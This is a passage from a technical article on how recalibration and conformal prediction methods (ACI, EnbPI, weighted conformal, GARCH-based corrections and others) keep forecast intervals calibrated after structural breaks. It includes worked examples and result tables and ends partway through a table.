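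On hourly speeds from the same city, recalibration raised the small Moirai model's per-step error on later windows from 0.105 to 0.117. The model's coverage had been too high at some times of day and too low at others. A separate map for each forecast step could correct such errors, but each map would have less data. With 50 independent windows, for example, the measured coverage of a 90% quantile has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. More flexible methods, such as the one in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021), make the correction depend on the forecast itself, which also requires more data.

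### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

Another approach updates the correction after every outcome and does not assume that the distribution stays the same. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can give calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no event on any sequence of outcomes, including one with regime shifts or one chosen by an adversary who knows the forecasting method.

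The forecaster has to randomise its probabilities. Otherwise an adversary could make it rain whenever the stated probability was below 50% and keep it dry on all other days, and the forecasts would never be calibrated. Foster and Vohra's forecaster draws each probability at random, and the adversary must choose the outcome before seeing the draw.

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless, as when rainy and dry days alternate and the forecast is always 50%. Kuleshov and Ermon (2016), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, therefore start from an existing model, divide its probabilities into narrow bins, and run a separate calibration algorithm in each. Within a bin, the model's forecast is almost constant, and a calibrated algorithm does at least as well as any constant forecast in the long run. The corrected forecasts are therefore calibrated and, in the long run, almost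 as accurate as the originals.

Kuleshov and Ermon prove that no algorithm can recalibrate a model's probabilities to arbitrary precision without losing accuracy if accuracy is measured with a score that isn't proper. Absolute error is one such score. Suppose every third day is rainy and the others are dry. A calibrated forecaster who can't see the pattern gives a 1/3 chance of rain every day and has an average absolute error of 0.44, while a forecaster who always gives a zero chance has an error of 0.33.

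*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) extends the method to whole predictive distributions. For any sequence of outcomes, the stated probability that an outcome falls below a given value matches the observed frequency in the long run, to within a chosen tolerance, and the CRPS is at most slightly worse than the original model's. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within a known range, and its error bound grows with that range. Heavy-tailed series have no natural limit, so the assumption could fail during a large shock, when the guarantee is most needed.

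All these guarantees concern averages over a long sequence. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, determine how long it has to be for yes-or-no forecasts. To reach a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ while worsening the squared error by at most $\varepsilon^2$, a forecaster needs on the order of

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{3}}$$

rounds, and they prove that no method can do better in general. Roughly, a forecaster who rounds probabilities to the nearest $\varepsilon$ uses about $1/\varepsilon$ different values, and checking the frequency for each one to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes. For an error of 5 percentage points, this means 20 values with 400 outcomes each, or 8,000 rounds if constants are ignored. With one forecast per trading day, that is 32 years. The earlier bounds were $1/\varepsilon^8$ for Kuleshov and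 Ermon's method and $1/\varepsilon^4$ for a 2024 improvement.

Calibration can be reached slightly faster when accuracy is not also required. Foster and Vohra's rate, also about $1/\varepsilon^3$, was the best known for nearly 30 years, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) improved the exponent.

These are worst-case rates, and ordinary data can be much easier. When Deshpande and colleagues recalibrated predictions of buildings' energy needs, the calibration error fell sharply within the first 10 batches of 10 observations. But this recalibrator was learning from scratch, with no data from an earlier regime.

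After a break, a long record of good forecasts can hide a new failure. Suppose a 90% quantile has covered 90% of outcomes for 1,000 days, then covers only 60% for the next 50. Average coverage over the whole record is still 88.6%, so a guarantee of calibration to within 2 points holds throughout. A recalibrator that weights all past days equally would hardly change the quantile. Its coverage estimate would take another 950 days to fall to 75%, halfway to the new value. The algorithms behind the guarantees work differently and may react sooner, but the guarantees don't require them to.

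Hu and colleagues tested their recalibration algorithm on a stream of data with a sudden change. A network classified 200,000 pictures as cats or dogs, and after the first 100,000 the researchers flipped each label with a probability of 20%. Recalibration reduced the calibration error over the whole stream from 0.154 to 0.012.

This result doesn't show how quickly the algorithm adapted, because the score combines both halves of the stream. Suppose the pictures in a group are labelled "dog" 100% of the time before the change and 80% afterwards. A constant forecast of 90% would be perfectly calibrated overall but wrong by 10 points in each half.

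### A regime missing from the record

The earlier example in which the standard deviation triples also shows what information recalibration lacks. The model always forecasts a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, which is correct on calm days, but the true standard deviation on turbulent days is 3. The table shows the 90% interval after recalibration on records with different shares of turbulent days.

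| Turbulent share of the record | Corrected 90% interval | Coverage on calm days | Coverage on turbulent days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±1.64 | 90% | 42% |
| 20% | ±2.37 | 98% | 57% |
| 50% | ±3.85 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 100% | ±4.93 | over 99.9% | 90% |

If the record contains only calm days, the model appears perfectly calibrated and the map changes nothing. A mixed record gives an interval that is too wide on calm days and too narrow on turbulent ones. Only a record with no calm days gives the right interval for turbulence, and that interval is three times too wide once calm returns. The institute that forecast COVID-19 deaths in New York faced this problem when it widened its intervals and later narrowed them.

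Relabelling is also limited to the values in the model's predicted distribution. The ±4.93 interval would need the model's 99.99996% quantile, which forecasters that issue only the 10% to 90% quantiles, or 100 sampled paths, don't provide. Multiplying the predicted standard deviation by a constant avoids this limit, but the forecaster still has to estimate the constant from past errors. On the first day of a new turbulent regime, those errors all come from the old regime, so coverage is 42% with or without recalibration.

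## What does conformal prediction guarantee once the data change?

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of any trained model's past errors to set the width of its prediction intervals. In the German electricity comparison described earlier, the two models with the best coverage used it. If the data are exchangeable, the intervals reach their nominal coverage for any model and any error distribution. A structural break violates exchangeability. Researchers have since proved other guarantees that need weaker assumptions or none, but each is weaker than it sounds.

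### An interval from nine errors

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's electricity price as 80 euros. On nine days outside its training data, its absolute errors, in order of size, were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 14 euros. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, uses the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ errors as the half-width of the interval, where

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% interval $k$ is 9, so the half-width is the largest error and the interval runs from 66 to 94 euros. For an 80% interval $k$ is 8, which gives 71 to 89. For a 95% interval $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinitely wide.

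The proof of coverage is short. The 90% interval misses only if tomorrow's error is larger than all nine earlier ones. If the ten errors are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of a miss is one in ten. In general, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, and the interval contains the outcome if that rank is at most $k$. Without ties,

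$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{covered})=\frac{k}{n+1}\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

*Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) gives a short version of the same argument, which does not depend on the model or on how heavy the tails are.

The probability is an average over the nine past errors as well as tomorrow's outcome. If those nine errors happen to be small, the interval is too narrow. The true coverage of a 90% interval varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for sets of nine errors and 1 point for sets of 999.

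The guarantee relies on all ten errors being equally likely to be the largest, which is no longer true after a break. If the spread triples overnight, tomorrow's error is far more likely than any of the others to be the largest. Coverage then falls to about 42%, as in the earlier Gaussian example, no matter how many errors the forecaster collected before the break. Even without a break, most time series are not exchangeable, because large errors tend to follow large errors.

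### Giving recent errors more weight

An obvious response is to count recent errors more heavily. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past error a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and add one imaginary infinite error with weight 1 to represent the unknown new one. The half-width is then the weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile of this list. They prove, with no assumption about the data, that

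$$P(\text{covered})\ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_i,\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the errors before and after swapping the $i$-th error with the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

The proof swaps the new error with the error at a random position, chosen with probabilities equal to the weights. Errors above the weighted quantile have at most a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, so the chosen position is among them with probability at most $\alpha$. Each swap changes that probability by at most $d_i$. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same swap to prove its version of the bound. If the data are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the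 weights do not reduce coverage.

Suppose the observations are independent, the weights shrink by a factor $\rho$ with each step into the past, and a break happened $k$ outcomes ago. The loss of coverage is then at most $\rho^k$. The table uses $\rho=0.99$, the value in the paper's experiments. The last column is calculated for the example in which the standard deviation triples, assuming a long record.

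| Outcomes since the break | Guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval | Coverage if the standard deviation triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 43% |
| 10 | none | 49% |
| 50 | 29% | 77% |
| 100 | 53% | 86% |
| 200 | 77% | 90% |

The guarantee is so much lower because it has to allow for any break, including one that makes all the old errors irrelevant. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the weight on errors from the old regime faster. But the imaginary infinite error always gets at least $1-\rho$ of the total weight, so every 90% interval is infinite if $\rho$ is below 0.9.

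In a simulation by Barber and colleagues with two abrupt changes, weighting raised the average coverage of 90% intervals from 83.5% to 88.4% and made them 14% wider. When they also refitted the forecasting model with more weight on recent data, coverage reached 90.6% and the intervals became 31% narrower than the unweighted ones, mostly because the forecasts were better.

They also forecast electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Unweighted intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes and weighted ones 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the same data into random order, the unweighted intervals covered 89.9%, which is good evidence that change over time caused the shortfall. In a third test, on the 2020 US presidential election, they used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the rest. Weighting by demographic similarity raised coverage from 74% to 82%, still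 well short of 90%.

### Sliding the window

EnbPI, introduced in *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020), replaces old errors instead of down-weighting them. It first trains a few dozen models, each on a random resample of the training data. For each training point, it averages the forecasts of the models not trained on that point and records the error. This avoids setting data aside for calibration. The interval for a new outcome comes from the quantiles of the last $T$ errors. When the outcome arrives, its error replaces the oldest one, without any retraining.

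The theory bounds the gap between actual and nominal coverage by

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(16T)}{T}}+4(L+1)\big(\delta_T^{2/3}+\delta_T\big)$$

where $\delta_T$ limits the model's error in estimating the predictable part of the outcome and $L$ limits how steeply the distribution function of the noise can rise. The bound assumes that all the noise in the window, and in the next outcome, comes from one distribution. A similar bound allows the noise to be correlated over time if the correlation fades. Neither covers a window with a break in it. Even without a break the numbers are loose: with 1,000 errors the first term alone is 1.18, which guarantees nothing, and it takes about 217,000 errors to bring that term down to 0.1. Xu and Xie present the bound as a worst case and rely on experiments for the rest.

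Those experiments used hourly solar radiation in Atlanta in 2018. With the first 10% of the year as training data and past radiation as the only input, 90% intervals from EnbPI covered 89.3% of outcomes. Adaptive conformal inference, described below, covered 82.8%, but both methods covered about 91% when trained on 28% of the year. Split conformal prediction with a fixed calibration set fell well short of the 90% target.

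In a harder test, the researchers trained EnbPI on January to March, deleted a quarter of the data and forecast five hours ahead. Average coverage was between 85% and 90% at every hour of the day. Measured over 30-day periods, however, coverage was much worse around August. The researchers attributed this to a change in the relation between inputs and radiation, which sliding the window had not fully corrected for.

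### Correcting the miss rate as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data and steer by the hits and misses themselves. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$ and builds each interval from the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the past errors. After each outcome it applies the update

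$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With their values of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so the rate settles only where there are nine hits for every miss. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, derive the same rule as gradient descent on the pinball loss.

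The guarantee rests on a lemma that $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. By convention, the prediction interval is infinite when $\alpha_t$ is below 0 and empty when it is above 1. Each step moves $\alpha_t$ by less than $\gamma$, so it could fall below $-\gamma$ only if it were already below 0 and fell again. That cannot happen, because an infinite interval always contains the outcome, which makes $\alpha_t$ rise. The upper bound holds for the same reason, since an empty interval always misses the outcome, which makes $\alpha_t$ fall.

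Adding up the updates from step 1 to step $T$ gives

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Since the lemma limits $\alpha_{T+1}$, the observed miss rate must approach the target:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

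This holds for any sequence of outcomes, with any number of breaks. If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$, which is 0.36 after 500 steps (two years of trading days) and 0.018 after 10,000 steps (40 years).

The algebra gives a tighter limit on overconfidence alone than the published bound does. Too many misses push $\alpha_{T+1}$ down, but it can't go below $-\gamma$, so the number of misses never exceeds the expected 10% of steps by more than $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/\gamma=21$. After 500 steps, the miss rate is at most 14.2%. The larger limit of 181 applies only to having too few misses.

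Infinite intervals enforce this limit. If the calibration errors stay fixed, 23 misses in a row lower the working miss rate from 0.1 to −0.0035, which makes at least the next seven intervals infinite.

### What long-run coverage leaves open

If the standard deviation triples, as in the example, and the forecaster keeps using calibration errors from the old regime, ACI can't widen the first interval after the break. The working miss rate then takes roughly 50 steps, with about 25 misses, to reach zero. After that, ACI achieves 90% coverage by making about two thirds of its intervals infinite, while the finite ones cover only about 71% of outcomes. Gibbs and Candès avoid the worst of this in practice by also updating the calibration errors, but their proof doesn't require this update.

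The bound also guarantees little within any one regime, because the limit on extra misses depends on the working rate when the regime begins. If the rate is 0.1, the limit is 21. But suppose the calibration errors came from turbulent days and a long calm period followed. The rate would have drifted up to about 0.58, the level at which the oversized errors give intervals of the right width for calm days. When turbulence returns, the limit is 117 extra misses, so the bound guarantees nothing for a turbulent spell of 100 days.

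The guarantee also doesn't limit the width of the intervals. A forecaster who repeatedly issues nine infinite intervals and then an empty one has exactly 90% coverage on any data, without looking at the data. Susmann and colleagues give the 50% version, which alternates between zero and infinite width. They therefore also measure regret, which is the forecaster's total pinball loss minus that of the best fixed width. The alternating forecaster's regret is infinite.

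Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage either. If every outcome is 1, every point forecast is 0, and the half-width is always 0.999, then the regret is tiny but the interval never contains the outcome.

Raising the step size $\gamma$ to 0.05 shrinks the bound from $181/T$ to $19/T$, but it makes the intervals swing between very narrow and very wide. In a simulation with constant Gaussian noise, Susmann and colleagues found that the total step-to-step change in interval width rose steeply with $\gamma$, while coverage stayed near its target. A small $\gamma$ gives smoother intervals, but they react too slowly to a break. Later variants of ACI learn the step size from the data.

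### No method can guarantee coverage in every situation

A user would rather have 90% coverage under today's conditions than 90% averaged over 40 years. This stronger property, conditional coverage, requires the stated probability to hold for each possible input $x$. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how close any method can come to conditional coverage.

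Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage exactly at each input value for all distributions, even with exchangeable data. If the inputs vary continuously, an interval with this guarantee must have infinite expected length at almost every $x$, because a finite record almost never contains another case with exactly the same input, and the outcomes at that input could follow any distribution. A method can meet the guarantee only trivially, for example by issuing the whole number line with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

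Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 90% coverage ($\alpha = 0.1$) within every group, however defined, that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of cases. A forecaster can meet it by issuing intervals with overall coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$, because even if all the misses fell in one group, they would make up at most a share $\alpha$ of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of days, such as the turbulent days in the earlier example, a forecaster needs roughly 99.5% intervals. For Gaussian errors, these are 1.7 times as wide as 90% intervals, and for Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom, they are 3.2 times as wide. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean or median.

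Running split conformal prediction separately in each of a few groups named in advance guarantees coverage within each group. The forecaster must know beforehand which group tomorrow belongs to and, for a 90% interval, have at least nine past errors from that group. A new regime fails this requirement because it has no past errors. EnbPI's theory guarantees conditional coverage in the limit, but only if the noise has the same distribution for every input.

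### Stocks and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the squared daily returns of 12 stocks. They refitted a GARCH model every day on the last 1,250 trading days and divided each error by the model's predicted variance. With a fixed miss rate, the coverage of 90% intervals strayed far from its target for several stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. But these figures average coverage over moving windows of 500 days, so a failure lasting a few weeks would hardly show.

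ACI also depended heavily on the volatility model. When the researchers stopped dividing the errors by the predicted variance, coverage swung much more widely, even with ACI. Dividing by the variance makes errors from calm and turbulent days comparable, so the GARCH model had already accounted for much of the change before ACI made any correction.

Their other test predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US election, with counties reporting from east to west. Coverage with a fixed miss rate dropped sharply whenever the count moved to a new time zone, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90% over windows of 300 counties.

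### A baseline with no training

The simplest conformal forecaster predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's, and sets its interval's half-width by ranking past day-to-day changes. *Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) compared this baseline with 19 other methods on 2,217 real series of traffic, electricity, weather and other data. Each method forecast one step ahead for 300 steps, with 95% intervals. In the table, NexCP is the weighted method of Barber and colleagues, SPCI is Xu and Xie's refinement of EnbPI, and CSP is an untrained method that draws on values from the same point in earlier seasons. A positive number in the last column means the baseline's interval score was worse.

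| Method | Series on which the baseline did better | Median difference in interval score |
|---|---|---|
| SPCI | 24% | +29% |
| ACI | 33% | +10% |
| EnbPI | 39% | +6% |
| NexCP | 39% | +6% |
| Quantile regression | 48% | +2% |
| CSP | 71% | −26% |

The untrained baseline performed as well as quantile regression and not much worse than EnbPI. Manokhin concludes that a learned method that can't beat this baseline doesn't justify its complexity. That standard is reasonable, but the learned conformal methods in this trial shared a simple linear model of past values and ran at default settings, so the result doesn't show that the baseline would rival a well-tuned network.

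Manokhin attributes the lead of methods such as ACI and SPCI to their ability to track changes in the data. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since an ensemble of conformal quantile regressions also beat the baseline on 72% of series. The series also weren't selected because they contained breaks.

At a nominal 95%, the baseline's average coverage was 91%, compared with 90% and 89% for the adaptive methods, ACI and SPCI. The baseline therefore missed nearly twice as often as stated, although Manokhin describes its coverage as well calibrated.

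After a lasting jump in level, the baseline typically misses only once, because the next forecast starts from the new level. It recovers more slowly from a change in spread, because its pool of past changes starts with 800 values and only grows. If the daily changes triple in size, the larger changes make up a fifth of the pool after 200 days, and by the earlier calculation for a mixed record, a 90% interval would still cover only 57% of outcomes.

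At longer horizons the baseline fails even without a break, because it keeps the one-step interval width at every horizon. On six seasonal datasets, with forecasts up to 24 or 30 steps ahead, its 95% intervals covered 76% of outcomes and its CRPS was the worst of eight methods. A version that repeats the value from one season earlier covered 85%. DeepNPTS, the only trained network in that test, had a better CRPS than either but covered 66%.

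## Can intervals react faster to a break?

A method that never discards old errors, like the untrained baseline, adjusts slowly when the spread of errors changes. Discarding old errors speeds up the adjustment but leaves fewer errors for estimating the width. A conformal 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors to be finite, and with exactly 19 its half-width is the largest of them.

| Errors kept | Standard deviation of true coverage, no break | New errors needed to reach 90% coverage after the spread triples |
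|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | about 9 |
| 99 | 2.2 points | about 49 |
| 499 | 1.0 point | about 249 |

The last column is calculated by ranking the errors. With a window of 99 errors, the half-width of a 95% interval is the fifth-largest error. After a break, new errors soon take all five top ranks, so after $m$ new errors the next one exceeds the half-width with probability $5/(m+1)$, which is 10% when $m$ is 49. A window of 499 errors keeps coverage within about one percentage point of its target in stable periods, but after a break coverage takes a trading year to recover even to 90%.

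### Keeping some of the old data

In 2007 the econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied how much data from before a break a forecaster should use. They showed that some old data can make forecasts more accurate, because the bias it adds may be smaller than the noise it removes. The simplest case is a forecaster who predicts the mean of $m$ new observations and $j$ old ones. If the mean shifted by $\delta$ and the standard deviation went from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is

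$$\left(\frac{j\delta}{m+j}\right)^2+\frac{m\sigma^2+j\sigma_0^2}{(m+j)^2}$$

If the spread hasn't changed, adding one old observation helps when $\delta^2<\sigma^2(1+1/m)$, or roughly when the shift is smaller than one standard deviation. After a larger shift, dropping the old data works better.

The window that gives the best point forecast can give a bad interval. Suppose the standard deviation triples from 1 to 3 and the mean does not change. Adding ten old observations to ten new ones cuts the variance of the estimated mean from 0.9 to 0.25. But the pooled variance of the errors is then 5 instead of 9, and a 90% Gaussian interval based on it covers only 78% of outcomes. A forecaster can avoid this by using a longer window for the interval's centre than for its width. The date of the break is usually uncertain too, and one of Pesaran and Timmermann's proposals is to average the forecasts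 from many windows instead of relying on one date.

### Running several step sizes at once

The step size of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) involves the same trade-off. Susmann and colleagues describe several successors that learn how fast to react.

Aggregated ACI (AgACI) runs copies of ACI with different step sizes, for example eight from 0.001 to 0.128. It scores each copy's lower and upper limits with the pinball loss, then averages the limits, giving more weight to copies with lower past losses. The two limits have separate weights, so the interval can be lopsided. It is unclear how to derive a coverage guarantee for AgACI.

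Dynamically tuned ACI (DtACI) gives each of its $K$ copies a single weight. After an outcome on which copy $k$ had pinball loss $L_k$, it updates the weights by

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,e^{-\eta L_k},\qquad w_k\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\tilde w_k+\frac{\sigma}{K}\sum_j\tilde w_j$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights respond to losses. The second step shares a small fraction $\sigma$ of the total weight equally. Without it, a fast copy that did badly through a long calm period would have almost no weight left when the break came. However, the proof of long-run coverage requires $\eta$ and $\sigma$ to shrink towards zero, and the weights then react more and more slowly.

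Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP) starts a new copy of its interval-updating algorithm at every step. In the usual setting, half of the copies last only eight steps, and others last much longer. A copy that starts after a break has no errors from the old regime counting against it, so it can gain weight quickly. SAOCP limits the excess pinball loss over stretches of any length, but the proof assumes that no error exceeds a known maximum.

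In a simulation by Susmann and colleagues, the standard deviation of the data rose from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through 500 steps. AgACI and DtACI kept their coverage, but SAOCP and a simpler gradient method covered too few outcomes. The researchers had set the maximum error for these last two methods from the first 50 steps, where the largest error is typically about 0.5. After the break, a 90% interval needed a half-width of 1.15. Both methods were therefore tuned to the old regime, as they would be in practice. The coverage figures average over the periods before and after the break, so they don't show how quickly AgACI and DtACI recovered.

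### Adjusting the width directly

ACI chooses a quantile of past errors, so it can't issue a finite interval wider than the largest error it has stored. Quantile tracking avoids this by adjusting the half-width $q_t$ itself:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha)$$

Conformal PID control extends this rule with a correction for the accumulated excess of misses and, optionally, a model that forecasts the next error.

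Faster control can produce inconsistent intervals when users need several confidence levels at once. Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, found that conformal PID adapted quickly but adjusted each level separately, so a 90% interval could fall inside an 80% one. On influenza data, none of its sets of intervals were in a valid order. Sorting the limits restored the order, but plain ACI was then better calibrated in many cases.

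One method replaces the fixed rule for adjusting intervals with a neural network that uses past errors, misses and interval widths. It was trained on ten weeks of COVID-19 hospital admissions and tested on the next 28, in 2021–22. Its average calibration error quickly fell below 0.1, while the other methods' errors were still high in week 10. The network had also learned from other regions, so faster adjustment may not be the only reason for its lower error.

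### Scaling by current volatility

Quantile tracking treats a narrow miss and an enormous one alike. A volatility model such as GARCH uses the size of the error $e_t$ to predict the next variance:

$$s_{t+1}^2=\omega+a\,e_t^2+b\,s_t^2$$

The table shows three methods applied to the earlier example, in which the standard deviation triples from 1 to 3. The new errors are assumed to be of typical size, and the GARCH parameters are $\omega=0.05$, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.85$. The tracker's step is 5% of the average error before the break.

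| New errors seen | Quantile of last 100 errors | Quantile tracking | GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 54% |
| 10 | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| 50 | 80% | 58% | 83% |

GARCH reacts much faster, but its coverage levels off at 83% because $\omega$ keeps pulling the variance towards its old average until someone refits the model. A single error of 6 also more than doubles the width of the next day's interval even when the regime hasn't changed, and the excess variance takes about two weeks to halve.

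*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) applies this idea to pretrained forecasters. Its method, VCPI, divides each past error by the spread the forecaster predicted at the time, fits a GARCH model to these ratios, and multiplies the forecaster's next spread by the correction the GARCH model predicts. Cho and Matteson prove that, after a very large jump in volatility, one GARCH update brings the interval's width closer to the correct width than quantile tracking does. The proof assumes that the first error after the jump is about as large as the new spread.

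The tests used 80% intervals for bike rentals, river flow, electricity demand and air pollution. The local error in the table is the typical gap between 80% and the actual coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 percentage points if misses were independent. Widths are relative to the forecaster's own intervals, and the results are for forecasts one to four steps ahead.

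| | River flow, Chronos: local error | Coverage | Width | Electricity demand, TimesFM: local error | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's own | 8.9 points | 82% | 1.00 | 10.3 points | 72% | 1.00 |
| ACI | 19.2 | 80% | 1.16 | 16.1 | 79% | 1.50 |
| Quantile tracking | 17.7 | 81% | 1.43 | 12.6 | 79% | 1.46 |
| VCPI | 6.2 | 80% | 0.89 | 4.8 | 79% | 1.19 |

On all four datasets and with all three forecasters, ACI brought overall coverage close to 80% but made local coverage less stable than it was with the forecaster's own intervals. This may be because ACI discarded useful information in the widths of those intervals. ACI and quantile tracking depend on their step sizes, but no setting that Cho and Matteson tried consistently came close to VCPI's performance. VCPI's advantage was less clear on bike rentals, because its intervals were often the widest and covered 82%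 to 85% of outcomes.

The correction weakens beyond four to eight steps ahead, because GARCH forecasts return to the long-run variance. Rolling coverage over 100 forecasts is also too coarse to show what happened in the first days after a break.

### Correcting the centre

Widening the interval is an inefficient way to correct for a shift in the level of a series. In a study by Susmann and colleagues, influenza forecasts stayed too low for much of the 2011–12 season. The conformal methods widened their intervals in both directions, which made the lower limits unrealistically low.

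A simple bias correction adds the average of the last ten errors to the next forecast. In the earlier example where the mean rises by two standard deviations, the original 90% interval covers 72% of outcomes after five errors from the new regime and 88% after ten. The correction is noisy, so even in calm periods the interval must be about 5% wider to cover 90%.

A one-off shock can make this correction harmful. A single error of 20 standard deviations in the average moves the next ten forecasts by about 2 standard deviations, and coverage falls to 37% even though the process hasn't changed. Using the median of the ten errors instead prevents this, but the median hardly responds to a real shift until about half of the errors come from the new regime.

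Refitting the forecasting model can also correct the centre, but the stored errors then come from older versions of the model. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all the errors in the window whenever a new outcome arrives. Each recomputed error is the one the current model would have made if it had been trained without that observation. Normally this would require a separate refit for every past observation, but for some models, including kernel ridge regression, there is a shortcut:

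$$R_i=\frac{|y_i-\hat f(x_i)|}{1-S_{ii}}$$

Here $S_{ii}$ is the influence of observation $i$ on its own fitted value. ACI or one of its successors then adjusts the working miss rate as usual.

In two simulations, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 steps, while the noise stayed the same. The table compares the same regression model with and without the adjustment, using 90% intervals and DtACI.

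| | First simulation: coverage | Width | Second simulation: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored errors | 95.2% | 4.16 | 93.5% | 2.64 |
| Recomputed errors | 90.4% | 2.92 | 90.1% | 2.15 |

The stored errors made the intervals too wide on average, presumably because large errors from just after the break were still in the record after the model had adapted. Recomputing the errors removes this excess width. It helps less when the noise itself grows, since a better model can't show how large future noise will be.

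Jun and Ohn also forecast the share price of the insurer AIG from its previous ten values, before and after the collapse of September 2008. Coverage dropped sharply for the other methods but stayed nearly constant when the errors were recomputed. But they averaged coverage over 250 days, so five misses in a row would lower it by only two percentage points.

### Borrowing errors from similar conditions

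If a similar regime has occurred before, a forecaster can use the errors from that period instead of waiting for new ones. *RareCP* (Heurich, Granz and Landgraf, 2026) compares the last 64 values of a series with earlier stretches, retrieves the errors that followed the most similar stretches, and sets the interval from their weighted quantiles. It keeps the sign of each error, so the interval can extend further on one side. A small network learns which features make two stretches similar, and ACI corrects any remaining drift in coverage.

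The table shows 80% intervals for one-step forecasts by TiRex, a pretrained forecaster. Scores and widths are relative to each series' standard deviation, and a lower interval score is better.

| | 10 datasets: score | Coverage | Width | 22 datasets: score | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past errors weighted equally | 0.72 | 79% | 0.36 | 1.09 | 77% | 0.48 |
| ACI | 0.69 | 80% | 0.38 | 1.06 | 80% | 0.53 |
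| RareCP | 0.61 | 80% | 0.38 | 1.01 | 75% | 0.48 |
| TiRex's own intervals | 0.59 | 80% | 0.39 | 0.83 | 80% | 0.50 |

On the ten datasets used to tune it, RareCP had the same coverage and average width as ACI but a better interval score, so its intervals were wider where they needed to be. Its advantage grew when the test series were longer and contained more repeated conditions. On the larger collection, its coverage fell to 75%, and Heurich and colleagues suggest that rare or abrupt changes are still difficult. TiRex's own intervals scored better than RareCP's in both tests, so retrieval is most useful for models that give only point forecasts. For a linear ARIMA model on the ten datasets, RareCP reduced the interval score from 0.90 to 0.68.

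A hidden-regime model makes the stronger assumption that the series switches between a few states, each with its own dynamics. Lu, Findling and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty*, combined a neural version with ACI and AgACI. They compared it with S4, a network without explicit regimes, and with a method that detects the latest break and trains only on the data since then. All had an adaptive conformal layer targeting 90% coverage. Each cell in the table gives coverage and median interval width.

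| Model | Simulated chaotic system | US unemployment | Sleep apnea recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden regimes | 91.0%, 0.13 | 89.3%, 0.73 | 90.4%, 3,507 |
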